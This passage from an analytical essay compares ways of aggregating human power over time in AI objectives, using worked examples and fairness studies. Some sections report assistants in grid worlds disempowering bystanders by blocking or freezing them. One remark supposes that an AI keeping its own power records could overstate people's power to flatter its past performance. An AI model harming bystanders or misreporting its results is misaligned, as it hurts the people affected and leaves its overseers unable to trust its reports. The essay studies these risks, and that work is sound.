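The 2025 version is the only one Heitzig and Potham have reported testing. Its reward for each moment is minus the time-slice cost, and the system maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, which is the 2026 objective with ρ = 1. In the experiment with the key and the locked door, ζ was 2, ξ was 1, η was 1.1 and both discount factors were 0.99. The robot first learned how the human would behave for each possible goal, assuming the human expects the worst from it, and then learned its own policy.

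With one human, the sum over people has a single term. Because ξ was also 1, the time-slice cost and the complete-lives cost both equal the sum of x^1.1 over time. The robot would have had the same objective under either order, so the five successful training runs are not evidence for either one.

From January to April 2026, Heitzig led a follow-up project at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams work on safety research. The project aimed to build software agents that softly maximise long-term human power. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham still described testing as future work. They announced a companion paper on estimating the measures in large environments and checking them empirically, and called for experiments with several AI agents and real people.

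Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) show in *When Empowerment Disempowers* why an objective should consider more than one human. In small grid worlds with several humans, they trained assistants to increase one person's "empowerment", an older measure of how much someone can control their surroundings, and found that this could significantly reduce another person's influence. They note that earlier work on such assistants assumed a single human in isolation.

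A test of the two orders could use grid worlds like these, provided that helping one person can leave the other worse off and that there are enough periods for people to change places. It would also need ξ or η to differ from 1. If both were 1 and there were no uncertainty, robots trained on the two formulas would again have the same objective.

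## AI policies that the two orders rank differently

When ξ and η differ from 1, the two formulas can favor different actions by the same AI system. Suppose a system provides legal advice, training, transport and other help that two equally large towns, A and B, rely on. It has too little for everyone and must choose a plan for the next two decades. If everyone in a town has the same power, the formulas rank the plans as if each town were one person.

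### Four plans and their costs

The four running examples become four plans. Under steady equality, the system splits its help evenly in both decades. Under lasting dominance, it serves A throughout. Under turns, it serves A for a decade and then B. Under shared rise and fall, it uses both decades' budget in the first. The town that waits its turn has 0 bits instead of 0.1, a small difference that matters below.

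The plans' scores use ξ = η = 2, ρ = 1 and no discounting. With these values, the formulas use x², where x = 2^(−I). x² is 0.004 for 4 bits, 0.125 for 1.5 bits, 0.871 for 0.1 bits and 1 for 0 bits. The time-slice formula squares the sum of x² for each decade, and the complete-lives formula squares the sum for each town.

Under lasting dominance, A contributes 0.004 and B 0.871 in each decade, which add up to 0.874 after rounding. The square of this sum is 0.765, so the time-slice cost over two decades is 1.53. In the complete-lives order, A's sum over the two decades is 0.008, which squares to almost zero, and B's is 1.741, which squares to 3.03, for a cost of 3.03. The table gives the costs for all four plans, where lower is better (own calculation).

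| Plan | A's bits | B's bits | Time-slice cost | Complete-lives cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady equality | 1.5, then 1.5 | 1.5, then 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Lasting dominance | 4, then 4 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 1.53 | 3.03 |
| Turns | 4, then 0 | 0, then 4 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Shared rise and fall | 4, then 0.1 | 4, then 0.1 | 3.03 | 1.53 |

The last two columns mirror each other. If each plan is written as a table with towns as rows and decades as columns, swapping rows and columns changes lasting dominance into shared rise and fall but leaves steady equality and turns the same. Since ξ and η are equal, one formula treats columns exactly as the other treats rows, so the values for lasting dominance and shared rise and fall change places between the two formulas.

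Squaring penalizes large sums disproportionately. A time-slice sum is large when both towns are powerless in the same decade, and a complete-lives sum is large when one town is powerless in both decades. The time-slice formula therefore penalizes a permanent underclass less than a decade in which nobody has power, while the complete-lives formula penalizes the underclass more.

The costs are easier to read as levels of steady equality. A cost of 1.53 is equivalent to everyone having about 0.6 bits throughout, 2.02 to about 0.5 bits, and 3.03 to about 0.35 bits (own calculation). Every unequal plan contains more bits in total than steady equality at 1.5, but both formulas rate it much lower because power above a bit or two improves the rating only slightly. Raising someone from 1.5 bits to 4 lowers x² by only 0.12, while letting them fall to 0.1 raises it by 0.75.

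Both formulas therefore choose an even split when one is available. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to divide resources equally unless power rises very steeply with resources. In this example, an even split at a single moment stops being the better choice if half the help gives each town less than about 0.5 bits (own calculation). That could happen with a specialist hospital, for example, because half a hospital would be of little use to either town. The system would then concentrate its help on one town, and the order of aggregation would determine whether it ever switched towns.

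### What each formula cannot distinguish

If the waiting town also has 0.1 bits under turns, the cost of turns is 1.53 in both orders. Turns then ties with lasting dominance in the time-slice order and with shared rise and fall in the complete-lives order.

These ties hold for every ξ and η. The time-slice cost doesn't depend on which town is ahead in a given decade, so it can't rank taking turns above lasting dominance when the levels of power are the same in both. Without discounting, the complete-lives formula gives the same result whether or not the bad decades of A and B coincide, because each town's sum is the same in any order.

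The mirror also requires the towns to be the same size. Under lasting dominance, each resident of B adds 3.03 to the complete-lives cost and everybody else adds almost nothing. Under shared rise and fall, everyone adds 0.76. If fewer than about a quarter of the people the system serves live in B, the complete-lives formula therefore ranks lasting dominance as better (own calculation). Comparing whole lives does not by itself protect a small underclass, since this ranking favors leaving B's residents powerless for good.

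The time-slice formula has the matching weakness. If two equally large towns live through many decades, and both are powerless in fewer than about a quarter of them, the formula ranks that history above lasting dominance.

### How η changes the ranking

In the time-slice formula, an η above 1 gives one terrible decade a higher cost than two decades that are half as bad, and an η below 1 gives it a lower cost. The next table (own calculation) sets ξ to 1 and compares two values of η. Costs are comparable only within a column.

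| Plan | Time slices, η = 0.5 | Time slices, η = 1.1 | Complete lives, η = 0.5 | Complete lives, η = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady equality | 1.68 | 1.37 | 2.38 | 1.27 |
| Lasting dominance | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.43 | 1.95 |
| Shared rise and fall | 1.72 | 2.09 | 2.43 | 1.95 |
| Turns | 2.06 | 2.14 | 2.50 | 2.09 |

With η = 0.5, the time-slice order prefers shared rise and fall to turns, the reverse of its ranking at ξ = η = 2. Under shared rise and fall, the sums of x for the two decades are 0.125 and 1.866, and their square roots add up to 1.72. Under turns, the sum is 1.0625 in each decade, and the square roots add up to 2.06. The system now also prefers shared rise and fall to lasting dominance, as the complete-lives formula did in the first table. A designer can remove that disagreement between the orders by choosing a low η, but the system will then prefer that everybody's bad years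 coincide.

Heitzig and Potham ruled this out in 2025 by requiring η to be above 1. But at the η of 1.1 used in their experiment, shared rise and fall (2.09) still beats turns (2.14), because the waiting town has 0 bits instead of 0.1. Turns win only when η exceeds about 1.15 with ξ = 1, or about 1.26 with ξ = 2. If the waiting town had 0.1 bits, turns would win at any η above 1 (own calculation).

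Changing the order in the 2025 objective while keeping its ξ of 1 would not protect B any better. In the complete-lives columns with ξ = 1, the result doesn't depend on whether the bad decades belong to the same town, so lasting dominance ties with shared rise and fall for every η, and both rank above turns.

### Alternating between 1 and 2 bits

There is no underclass in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, where two people either alternate between 1 and 2 bits or rise together from 1 to 2. With the paper's settings, the time-slice order ranks alternating slightly ahead of rising together (1.457 against 1.467).

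Without discounting, the complete-lives order ranks these futures equally, because each person has one period with 1 bit of power and one with 2 bits, and it doesn't matter which comes first. The cost is 1.368 either way (own calculation).

With discounting, the complete-lives formula breaks the tie for a different reason. It ranks alternating above rising together because one person gets the better period sooner, but it ranks giving both people 2 bits first and 1 bit later higher still. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the time-slice formula still ranks alternating above the other two policies.

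Alternating is not obviously fairer. When two people rise together, neither ever has more power than the other, so there is no inequality on McKerlie's simultaneous segments view. Alternating produces a gap of 1 bit in each period. A formula that compares people at each moment still ranks alternating higher when η is above 1, because it also penalizes periods in which everyone has little, and that penalty then outweighs the one for inequality.

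The size of the preference matters more than its direction. With ξ = η = 2, the costs are 0.195 for alternating and 0.266 for rising together from 1 bit to 2. To keep the two people's bad periods from coinciding, the system would accept lowering each person's better period by up to 0.44 bits, from 2 to 1.56 (own calculation). Someone who compares whole lives would say that this made both lives worse for nobody's benefit. With the settings of 2025, the sacrifice would be only about 0.02 bits.

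The complete-lives formula involves the opposite sacrifice. Suppose A could have 1 bit in both periods and B could have 2. With ξ = η = 2, the system would again accept having A and B alternate between 1 bit and 1.56 instead. The more powerful person in each period would then have 1.56 bits rather than 2, which a defender of time slices could call a loss at every moment.

### How long each turn lasts

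If the bits are fixed in advance, both formulas give yearly turns and ten-year turns the same value over two decades, apart from discounting, because either way one town is powerful each year and each town has ten good years. But the length of the turns could matter a great deal to the people who wait.

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* how easily a total can hide this. They trained between two and ten software agents in a game where the agents repeatedly race for one valuable resource. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. If several arrive together, each gets a smaller share, and if they all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The group does best when the agents take turns.

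With three or more agents, the average total reward was more than 92 per cent of the highest total, so the result looked fair over the whole run. But the agents took turns less well than agents that moved at random, scoring 3 to 120 per cent worse on a measure of how regular the waits were and how evenly the wins were spread. With two agents, one monopolised the resource, which the comparison of total rewards did detect. Papadopoulos and colleagues present this as a finding about measurement because they used a simple learning method, and better learners might coordinate.

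Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power captures part of what the totals miss, because it discounts goals a person has to wait for. In the earlier example, B was certain of a choice among sixteen outcomes and had 3.7 bits when the wait reduced the value of future outcomes by 10 per cent. If future outcomes instead lose 10 per cent of their value for each year of waiting, B has 1.5 bits with ten years to wait and 0.3 with twenty (own calculation). Both orders therefore favour short turns over long ones, but only if the system computes each person's power in full instead of assigning the waiting town a fixed level.

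### Tossing a coin for lasting dominance

An AI system might also toss a fair coin to decide which town to serve permanently. The winner has 4 bits in both decades, and the loser has 0.1. Either result is lasting dominance, but under the published complete-lives formula with ξ = η = 2, this plan ranks above guaranteed turns.

As in the earlier coin toss, the formula averages over chance within each life. The winner's sum of x² is 0.008 and the loser's is 1.741, so each town's expected sum is 0.874. Squaring this and adding the results for the two towns gives 1.53. Guaranteed turns give a worse total, 2.02.

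Averaging last removes the advantage because the complete-lives cost is 3.03 whichever town wins. The table includes a plan that tosses a new coin each decade (own calculation).

| Plan | Chance averaged within each life | Chance averaged last |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates for certain | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| One coin toss decides who dominates for good | 1.53 | 3.03 |
| A new coin toss each decade, with 0.1 bits for the loser | 1.53 | 2.28 |
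| Guaranteed turns, with 0.1 bits for the waiting town | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Guaranteed turns, with 0 bits for the waiting town | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The published formula gives the same score to the three middle plans, although one of them always leaves a town powerless for two decades and another never does. The time-slice formula also gives all three the same score, 1.53, but for a different reason. It already averages last, but in every possible future, each decade has one powerful town and one powerless town.

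The same problem arises in training AI systems to serve several users. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy that gives one of two users, chosen with equal chances, a reward of 1 and the other nothing with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. It measures fairness with the geometric mean, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards. If each user's rewards are averaged over runs before the geometric mean is taken, the random policy scores 0.5 and beats the steady one. If the geometric mean is taken for each run and then averaged, the random policy scores 0, because in every run one of the users gets nothing.

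Fan and colleagues average last, and they prove that this makes the problem harder. With the geometric mean, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in general (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution). This holds even when the environment involves no chance, because the problem includes dividing indivisible items fairly among people. Averaging first has an efficient solution. Their proof doesn't cover Heitzig and Potham's formula, but it suggests that getting the better verdict may require more computation.

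*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies that randomise can be fairer to users than policies that do not. How much this helps over a lifetime depends on how often the system draws lots. When chance is averaged last, a single toss with a permanent result is 98 per cent worse than guaranteed turns with the same levels of power. A new toss in each of two periods is 49 per cent worse, and a new toss in each of twenty periods is only about 5 per cent worse (own calculation). The gap shrinks because few people lose nearly all of their tosses when there are many.

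Another drawback of averaging last is that it rates the coin toss no better than simply choosing A, although the toss gives B a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to judging lotteries only by their outcomes, arguing that a coin toss is fairer to the person who might lose than choosing the winner outright. A designer who agrees could average the two columns of the table. The single toss would then score 2.28, better than certain dominance at 3.03 but worse than guaranteed turns at 2.02. To put the toss ahead of turns, the designer would have to give the first column more than about two thirds of the weight (own calculation).

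### Depending on a system that might fail

The same choice about how to treat chance affects how much a system should let people depend on it. Suppose the system can help both towns enough to give everyone 4 bits in both decades, but people lose the ability to manage without it. If the system fails after the first decade, everyone drops to 0.1 bits. It could instead give more modest help that leaves everyone with 1.5 bits whether or not it survives.

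With ξ = η = 2, the time-slice formula ranks dependence higher if the chance of failure is below about 4 per cent. The threshold for the complete-lives formula is about 8 per cent if it averages over possible futures last, because a shared collapse then counts as half as bad as it does under the time-slice formula. The published version has a threshold of about 28 per cent (own calculation). It first averages the future in which the system works with the future in which it fails within each life, and the result looks like a tolerable life for everyone.

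Heitzig and Potham suggest building a chance of failure into the system's model of the world so that the system avoids making people dependent on it. They treat the possibility that the system becomes corrupted and starts to reduce human power in a similar way. These figures show that the precaution is much weaker in the published complete-lives formula than in the time-slice one, even with an accurate estimate of the risk.

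### Assistants that disempower bystanders

An assistant that works for one person and ignores others nearby can bring about lasting dominance even if nobody plans it, as Yang and colleagues found in their grid worlds. A later version of their paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), measures how often this happens.

Each of its worlds is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander walk towards goals that reappear somewhere else once reached. The assistant moves boxes and learns to increase the user's empowerment, which here means how much the user's next three moves determine where the user ends up. It gets no information about anyone's goals, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. For comparison, a second kind of assistant infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it.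 An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | It increases the user's empowerment | It pursues the user's inferred goal |
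|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of assistant was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

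The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. When it could only push boxes, it sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander brought no benefit.

The percentages don't show how often assistants would disempower bystanders elsewhere. The program that generates the layouts starts the user where boxes can trap them, so that the assistant has something to do. The definition also counts any loss of empowerment, however small, as disempowerment. The bystander follows a fixed pathfinding method and never learns to work around the assistant.

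Yang and colleagues also tried to fix this by maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals than with the assistant that served only the user, and the bystander reached more.

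A plain sum removes the assistant's bias towards the user, but it ignores inequality and would rank steady equality last of the four plans for the towns. In a grid world, suppose an action raises the user's power from 3 bits to 4 and lowers the bystander's from 1 to 0.1. The sum rises by 0.1, so an assistant with the joint objective would take the action. With ξ = 2, the combined cost at that moment rises from 0.27 to 0.87, so an assistant using Heitzig and Potham's measure would refuse (own calculation).

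That refusal would rank higher under both orders if the same person always lost. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find a time to meet. If every team had such an assistant and a different team got the rooms each week, the time-slice cost would be the same as if the manager always got them, but the complete-lives cost would be lower if ξ is above 1. The experiments cover only the manager's case, because the user stays the same throughout each run.

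## Whether an AI system must remember past power

An AI system that compares people's power over whole lives needs a record of how much power each person has had so far, because its next decision depends partly on that. Similarly, a scheduling assistant can give the meeting rooms to a different team each week only if it has a record of which teams have already had them. The complete-lives formula published by Heitzig and Potham does not include such a record. Its lifetime figure, L_h, includes a person's power only from the present moment on, so the formula compares remaining lives.

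### Remaining lives and whole lives

McKerlie describes a view of this kind, which he calls future-directed egalitarianism. On this view, the past differs fundamentally in moral importance from the present and the future. Egalitarians who hold it try to equalise what people will have from today on and ignore what they have already had.

Suppose that A had 4 bits in period 1 and B had 0. In period 2, the system can give B the promised turn, which leaves A with 0 bits and B with 4, split its help, which gives each half a bit, or serve A again. As before, ξ and η are 2, ρ is 1 and there is no discounting, so the formula squares each person's sum of x² and adds the results. For half a bit, x² is 0.5 (own calculation).

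| Period 2 | A's bits | B's bits | Cost over whole lives | Cost from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes the promised turn | 0 | 4 | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| The system splits its help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| A has a second term | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Under the split, for example, B's whole-life sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which squares to 2.25, and A's is 0.504, which squares to about 0.25. If only power from now on counts, each has 0.5, and the squares add up to 0.50.

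The forward-looking planner therefore drops B's turn. If it could not split its help, it would be indifferent between serving B and serving A again, although A has just had a whole period with 4 bits. Before period 1, nobody had a past, so the two ways of counting agreed, and the planner would have ranked "A, then B" (2.02) above "A, then a split" (2.50). It changes its plan halfway through even though nothing unexpected has happened, which is the instability Kappel noted in future-directed views.

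How much the two planners disagree depends on how useful a split is. The forward-looking planner drops the turn whenever a split would give each person more than about 0.25 bits, while the whole-life planner does so only above about 0.72 bits (own calculation).

The whole-life verdict is not obviously fairer, since it leaves A without power for a period. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever be powerless would also choose the split. But the forward-looking formula doesn't favor the split for that reason, because it gives the same score to leaving B powerless for a second period as to leaving A powerless for one.

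One remedy is for the system to make binding promises. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system's model of the world should record its past commitments and offer it only the actions they allow. If the system had promised B the second period, it would keep the promise under either way of counting. But their proof that commitments help does not cover this case, because B needs the system to commit to a plan it would otherwise abandon. A promise also protects only people whose disadvantage somebody planned. If B had lost the first period to a flood, there would be no promise to keep, and only a record of the past could show that B was behind.

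The time-slice formula avoids the problem. When ρ is 1, period 1 adds about 1.01 to the cost of every option, so counting it doesn't change which option is best. In period 2, the split costs 1.00 and the other two options cost 1.01 each. Because the formula is separable by times, the system doesn't need to remember who had power before.

### A running total for each person

The whole-life planner needs surprisingly little information about the past. Let p be a person's sum of x² so far and f their sum from now on. With ξ = 2, that person's cost is

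(p + f)² = p² + 2pf + f²

Nothing the system does now can change p². The forward-looking formula counts f² but leaves out 2pf, the term that makes future powerlessness count for more when a person has been powerless before. For B, p is 1, so a further 0.5 under the split makes this term add 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 to the cost. For A, p is only 0.004, so with the same 0.5 the term adds only 0.004. The system therefore needs only the running total p for each person, not a full history of their life. When ξ is 1, the cost is p + f, and the system can forget the past.

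Discounting complicates this. A system that plans whole lives from the start with a discount factor of 0.99 per step gives the opening moment more weight than any later one. To stick to that plan, at step 100 it must still give the opening moment about 2.7 times the weight of the present (1/0.99¹⁰⁰, own calculation). If it weighted the past and the present equally, it would again revise its plan partway through.

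Standard planning methods assume that the best next action depends only on the present state of the world. This assumption fails if fairness depends on history, because two situations can look identical even though different people have been ahead. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) explains how to solve this by including a running total in the state. A situation in which A has had 4 bits and B none then counts as a different state from one in which B has had 4 and A none, and the standard methods work again.

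In the example, the total cost after period 1 is 1.00. B's turn raises it by 1.02 and the split raises it by 1.50, so a planner that compares only the increases chooses correctly (own calculation). The increases from each period add up to the final cost, as step-by-step methods require. These methods average over chance last, so they would also rate a single coin toss for lifelong dominance below taking turns. As in the time-slice order, a person's power at each step depends on what the system will do later.

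Alamdari and colleagues also prove which records a finite memory can keep exactly. The record must have finitely many possible values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to work out the value by reading the history one step at a time. Whether B has had a turn meets these conditions, but a total that can grow forever does not. A system that runs for a limited time may still never run out of memory for such a total.

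### How the cost grows with the number of people

Suppose a system adds each person's x² to the record once a year for twenty years and rounds the totals to the nearest tenth. Each total then has about 200 possible values, which gives about 40,000 combinations for two people and about 10²³ for ten (own calculation). The planner may need a separate decision for each combination in every situation that could arise.

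Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, prove in general that with an exact memory, the number of possible values for each person grows in proportion to time, and the number of combinations of these values grows exponentially with the number of people. This fits the earlier finding by Fan and colleagues that averaging last makes the planning problem hard.

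A neural network can take each person's total as an extra input, so ten people would add only ten inputs. It can learn to respond sensibly to totals it was not trained on, so it does not need to list every combination. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a network actually learns to be fair.

### Experiments with remembered totals

Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in a simulated doughnut shop. The shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and has five customers, each of whom is at the counter with probability 0.8. A learning program chooses who gets the doughnut and wastes it if that person is away. At each step, the program's reward is higher the more equally it has shared the doughnuts so far.

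One version of the program stored every customer's count, and another stored only how far each customer was ahead of the lowest. A third reset all the counts to zero whenever they were equal. A fourth kept no explicit record but used a recurrent network, which learns what to retain. The researchers' own method, FairQCM, stored every count and also trained on imagined experience. After each real step, it calculated what the result would have been with different starting counts, for up to 32 alternatives. This requires no further interaction with the shop, because the rule for updating the counts is known.

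FairQCM scored highest of the learning programs over ten runs. The recurrent network did better than some of the programs with exact counts. The results were similar in a simulation of a bank lending to four people in two groups. Members of one group started with a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and members of the other with a 90 per cent chance. Over 40 steps, the bank had to lend equally often to both groups and make a 10 per cent profit. All the programs met the profit target, and FairQCM came closest to giving both groups the same number of loans.

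These experiments compare ways of using a memory. Every learning program had one, so the results do not show how much a memory adds. The programs' objective also differed from both orders, because it compared people's totals so far at every step and then added up the results.

A vaccine example from the same paper shows the difference this makes. Two countries are each to receive 40,000 doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. The table adds a plan that alternates monthly between the countries, and gives the gaps between the countries in doses (own calculation).

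| Deliveries | Gap in final totals | Gaps in each month's deliveries, added up | Gaps in totals so far, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Half to each, every month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing final totals corresponds to the complete-lives order, and comparing each month's deliveries corresponds to the time-slice order. Neither comparison distinguishes long turns from short ones. Comparing running totals every month does, because a long turn lets one country get further ahead. Distinguishing them may be the most useful thing a memory adds for people who have to wait for power.

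COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, used a record of this kind. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took each country's past allocations into account. Alamdari and colleagues note that the programme has drawn various criticisms.

### Memories that fade

There are many options between remembering all past power and remembering none. Kumar and Yeoh multiply the old total by a factor below 1 at every step before adding the new amount. With a factor of 0.9, an event loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps, and all steps together count as much as ten fully remembered ones. With 0.99, the half-life is about 69 steps, and all steps together count as much as 100 fully remembered ones. The total can never exceed a fixed ceiling, so the number of possible values stops growing with time, but it still grows exponentially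 with the number of people.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients and two indivisible resources at each step. Each recipient's need varied at random between 0 and 1, except that the needs of two privileged recipients always fell between 0.8 and 1. A program that always served the greatest need would keep favouring those two. The learning program's reward was 90 per cent fairness and 10 per cent efficiency. The fairness part was the change in a measure of everyone's remembered totals. They varied the run length from 100 to 10,000 steps and repeated every setting ten times.

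A program with no memory produced high inequality at every run length. A program with a full memory did well in runs of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the program with no memory. Programs with fading memories learned to share at every run length. The best rate of fading depended on the measure of fairness. A factor of 0.9 was enough when the measure was the product of everyone's totals, which responds to each allocation. The program needed 0.99 when the measure was the lowest total, which often doesn't change after an allocation.

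All the programs trained for one million steps, which is 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps (own calculation). The programs with fading memories managed with the same training, so full memory was clearly worse in this test. But the network received totals that kept growing, so some of the failure may come from the size of the numbers rather than from remembering too much. Kumar and Yeoh also define a version that uses averages over time, which stay small, but they did not include it in the experiment.

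B can also lose a turn if the system's memory of past power fades. In the earlier example, the system gives B the second period only if the first still has more than about 51 per cent of its original weight (own calculation). The memory's half-life must therefore be at least about as long as A's turn. If a turn lasts ten years and the record keeps 90 per cent of its weight each year, only 35 per cent is left at the end, and B loses the turn. Even a factor of 0.99 gives a half-life of only ten weeks if the steps are days.

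Kumar and Yeoh justify fading partly by psychological research, which finds that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. This research describes how people judge, but it doesn't show that B's claim weakens with time. Kappel distinguishes between how far away an event is and whether it lies in the past or the future. A fading memory gives less weight to more distant events, while the published complete-lives formula ignores the past, however recent. A designer could accept either idea without the other. Any rate of fading is also a choice about the length of time that matters, so it can be called arbitrary just as a choice of segment length can.

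### Fairness in every round and fairness overall

If the system could be fair in each period as well as over whole lives, it would have less need to make up for the past. Researchers in temporal fair division study when this is possible. They usually consider a division fair if it is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have somebody else's share. When items are indivisible, such a division is often impossible, so researchers also accept a weaker standard, in which removing one item from the other person's share would end the envy.

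Suppose two people divide two indivisible items in each round, one worth 3 to both of them and one worth 1. The near miss requires them to take one item each. Over two rounds they can swap, so that both end up with 4. Over three rounds they can't end up equal this way, because each round puts one of them 2 ahead, and three gaps of 2 can't cancel out. Both could still end up with 6 if one person took the item worth 3 in the first two rounds and the other took everything else, but then the first person would get nothing in the third round (own calculation).

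Ayumi Igarashi and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for two people who divide the same items every round. If the number of rounds is even, some sequence of allocations is envy-free overall and close to envy-free in each round. With more people, an allocation that is envy-free overall always exists if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, but it is harder to guarantee that each round is fair too.

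The items may also differ from round to round, as an AI system's opportunities to help probably would. Benjamin Cookson and colleagues showed that if the system knows in advance what is coming, two people can stay close to envy-free both within each round and in their totals after every round. With three or more people, keeping the totals close to envy-free can be impossible. In one known case with three people and 23 items, no allocation does so throughout unless somebody gives back an item they already have.

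The problem is much easier if everyone values the items identically, because the system can always give the next item to whoever has the least so far. It must keep a running total for each person, but it doesn't need to forecast what will arrive.

These results give limited reassurance about power. If a round has only one item, any allocation passes the test, because the test sets aside one item and nothing else is left to envy. A period in which A has 4 bits and B has 0 could therefore pass. The theorems are most useful when the system's help comes in many small pieces that it can divide between people within each period, such as hours of legal advice, and least useful for something like a specialist hospital, which goes to one town or the other. They also assume that the values of items add up, but two kinds of help may give someone much more power together than the sum of what each gives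 separately.

### Records about particular people

Both orders require an estimate of how much power each person has now. Comparing whole lives also requires the system to recognise the same person decades later and to keep a running total of their power in the meantime. Heitzig and Potham hope their approach can rely mostly on statistical data about human goals, so that the system needs no data about what a particular person might want. Keeping a running total for each person loses some of this advantage.

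The record could be small, since the formula needs only one number per person. But a high total of past powerlessness may reveal that someone spent years in prison, in an abusive home or seriously ill. If A seized control of the system, A could also see from the record which people had been easiest to control.

A system could keep totals for groups, as COVAX did for countries. The lending experiment also stored only how many loans each of the two groups had received. This protects individuals, but the bank could give all of one group's loans to a single member and still look fair. Group totals therefore hide the lasting disadvantage that comparing whole lives is meant to reveal.

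Errors in the record can also change who gets help. In the earlier example, B loses the promised turn if the record lists B's power in the first period as half a bit instead of 0 (own calculation). That is a small error for a quantity nobody can observe directly. Power depends on what would have happened if someone had pursued goals they may never have had, and once the situation has passed, nobody can test the estimate.

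Small errors in the same direction add up. Suppose the record understates a person's x² by 0.01 every year. With a full memory, the total is 0.5 too low after fifty years. With a memory that keeps 90 per cent of its weight each year, the error never exceeds 0.1 (own calculation). Fading therefore limits both the damage from bad estimates and the number of possible totals, but it also gradually erases real disadvantages from the record.

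People would also have reasons to dispute the totals. Wagland describes claims that today's old people have had more than their fair share of benefits over their lives. If those claims are true, the complete-lives view implies that society should cut old people's benefits and give more to younger people, so the result depends heavily on who calculates the totals. People who expect help in return for past powerlessness have an incentive to exaggerate it. If an AI system keeps its own record, overstating how much power people had would make its past performance look better. Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world. An independent body could keep the record instead, and people could have the right to see and correct their own totals, but that body would hold the sensitive data.

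## Births, deaths and lives of unequal length

Running totals of power are easy to compare when two people have lived through the same periods, as A and B have in every example so far. But people are born and die at different times, so a system that compares them has to decide whether someone who dies at thirty has had less power than someone who lives to eighty, and what to enter in the table for a person who is dead or not yet born.

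### People who never meet

Suppose everyone lives for two periods, one person is born in each period, and people's options grow as technology improves.

| Bits of power | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in period 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | 3 |
| Born in period 2 | – | 2 | 3 | – | 5 |
| Born in period 3 | – | – | 3 | 4 | 7 |

People alive in the same period always have equal power, so an egalitarian who compares people at each moment finds no inequality here. One who compares complete lives finds a gap of 4 between the first person and the third, although the first dies before the third is born. Galanis and Veneziani's definition of equality between complete lives requires everyone to have the same total power, whenever they were born.

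The case for such comparisons is that people don't choose when they are born, just as they don't choose where. The case against is that the first and third people have no relationship in which one could dominate the other, and nothing can raise a dead person's total. Once the first person has died, strict lifetime equality even gives a reason to hold everyone else down to 3 bits. The published formulas never give such a reason, because they always count more power as an improvement.

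While the first person is alive, the way power is compared can change what a system does. Suppose the system can give one person an extra bit in period 2. The time-slice formula ranks both choices equally, since each person has 2 bits. With ξ = η = 2, a complete-lives formula that includes the past favours the older person, who had only 1 bit before. Its loss is 0.077 if the older person gets the bit and 0.099 if the younger person does. The published version counts only from period 2 on and favours the younger person, who has another period to come (own calculation).

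The time-slice formula compares earlier people with later ones only when it combines the periods. If generations don't overlap, live for one period each, are equal within themselves and have the same size, the two formulas rank every pair of futures alike. For example, both rank 2 bits for each of two successive generations above 1 bit for the first and 3 for the second. Their rankings can differ when generations differ in size. If the generation with less power doubles in size, the penalty for its lack of power doubles in the complete-lives formula but quadruples in the time-slice formula when η is 2, so each person's lack of power counts for more in a period with more people (own calculation).

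### Discounting by date of birth

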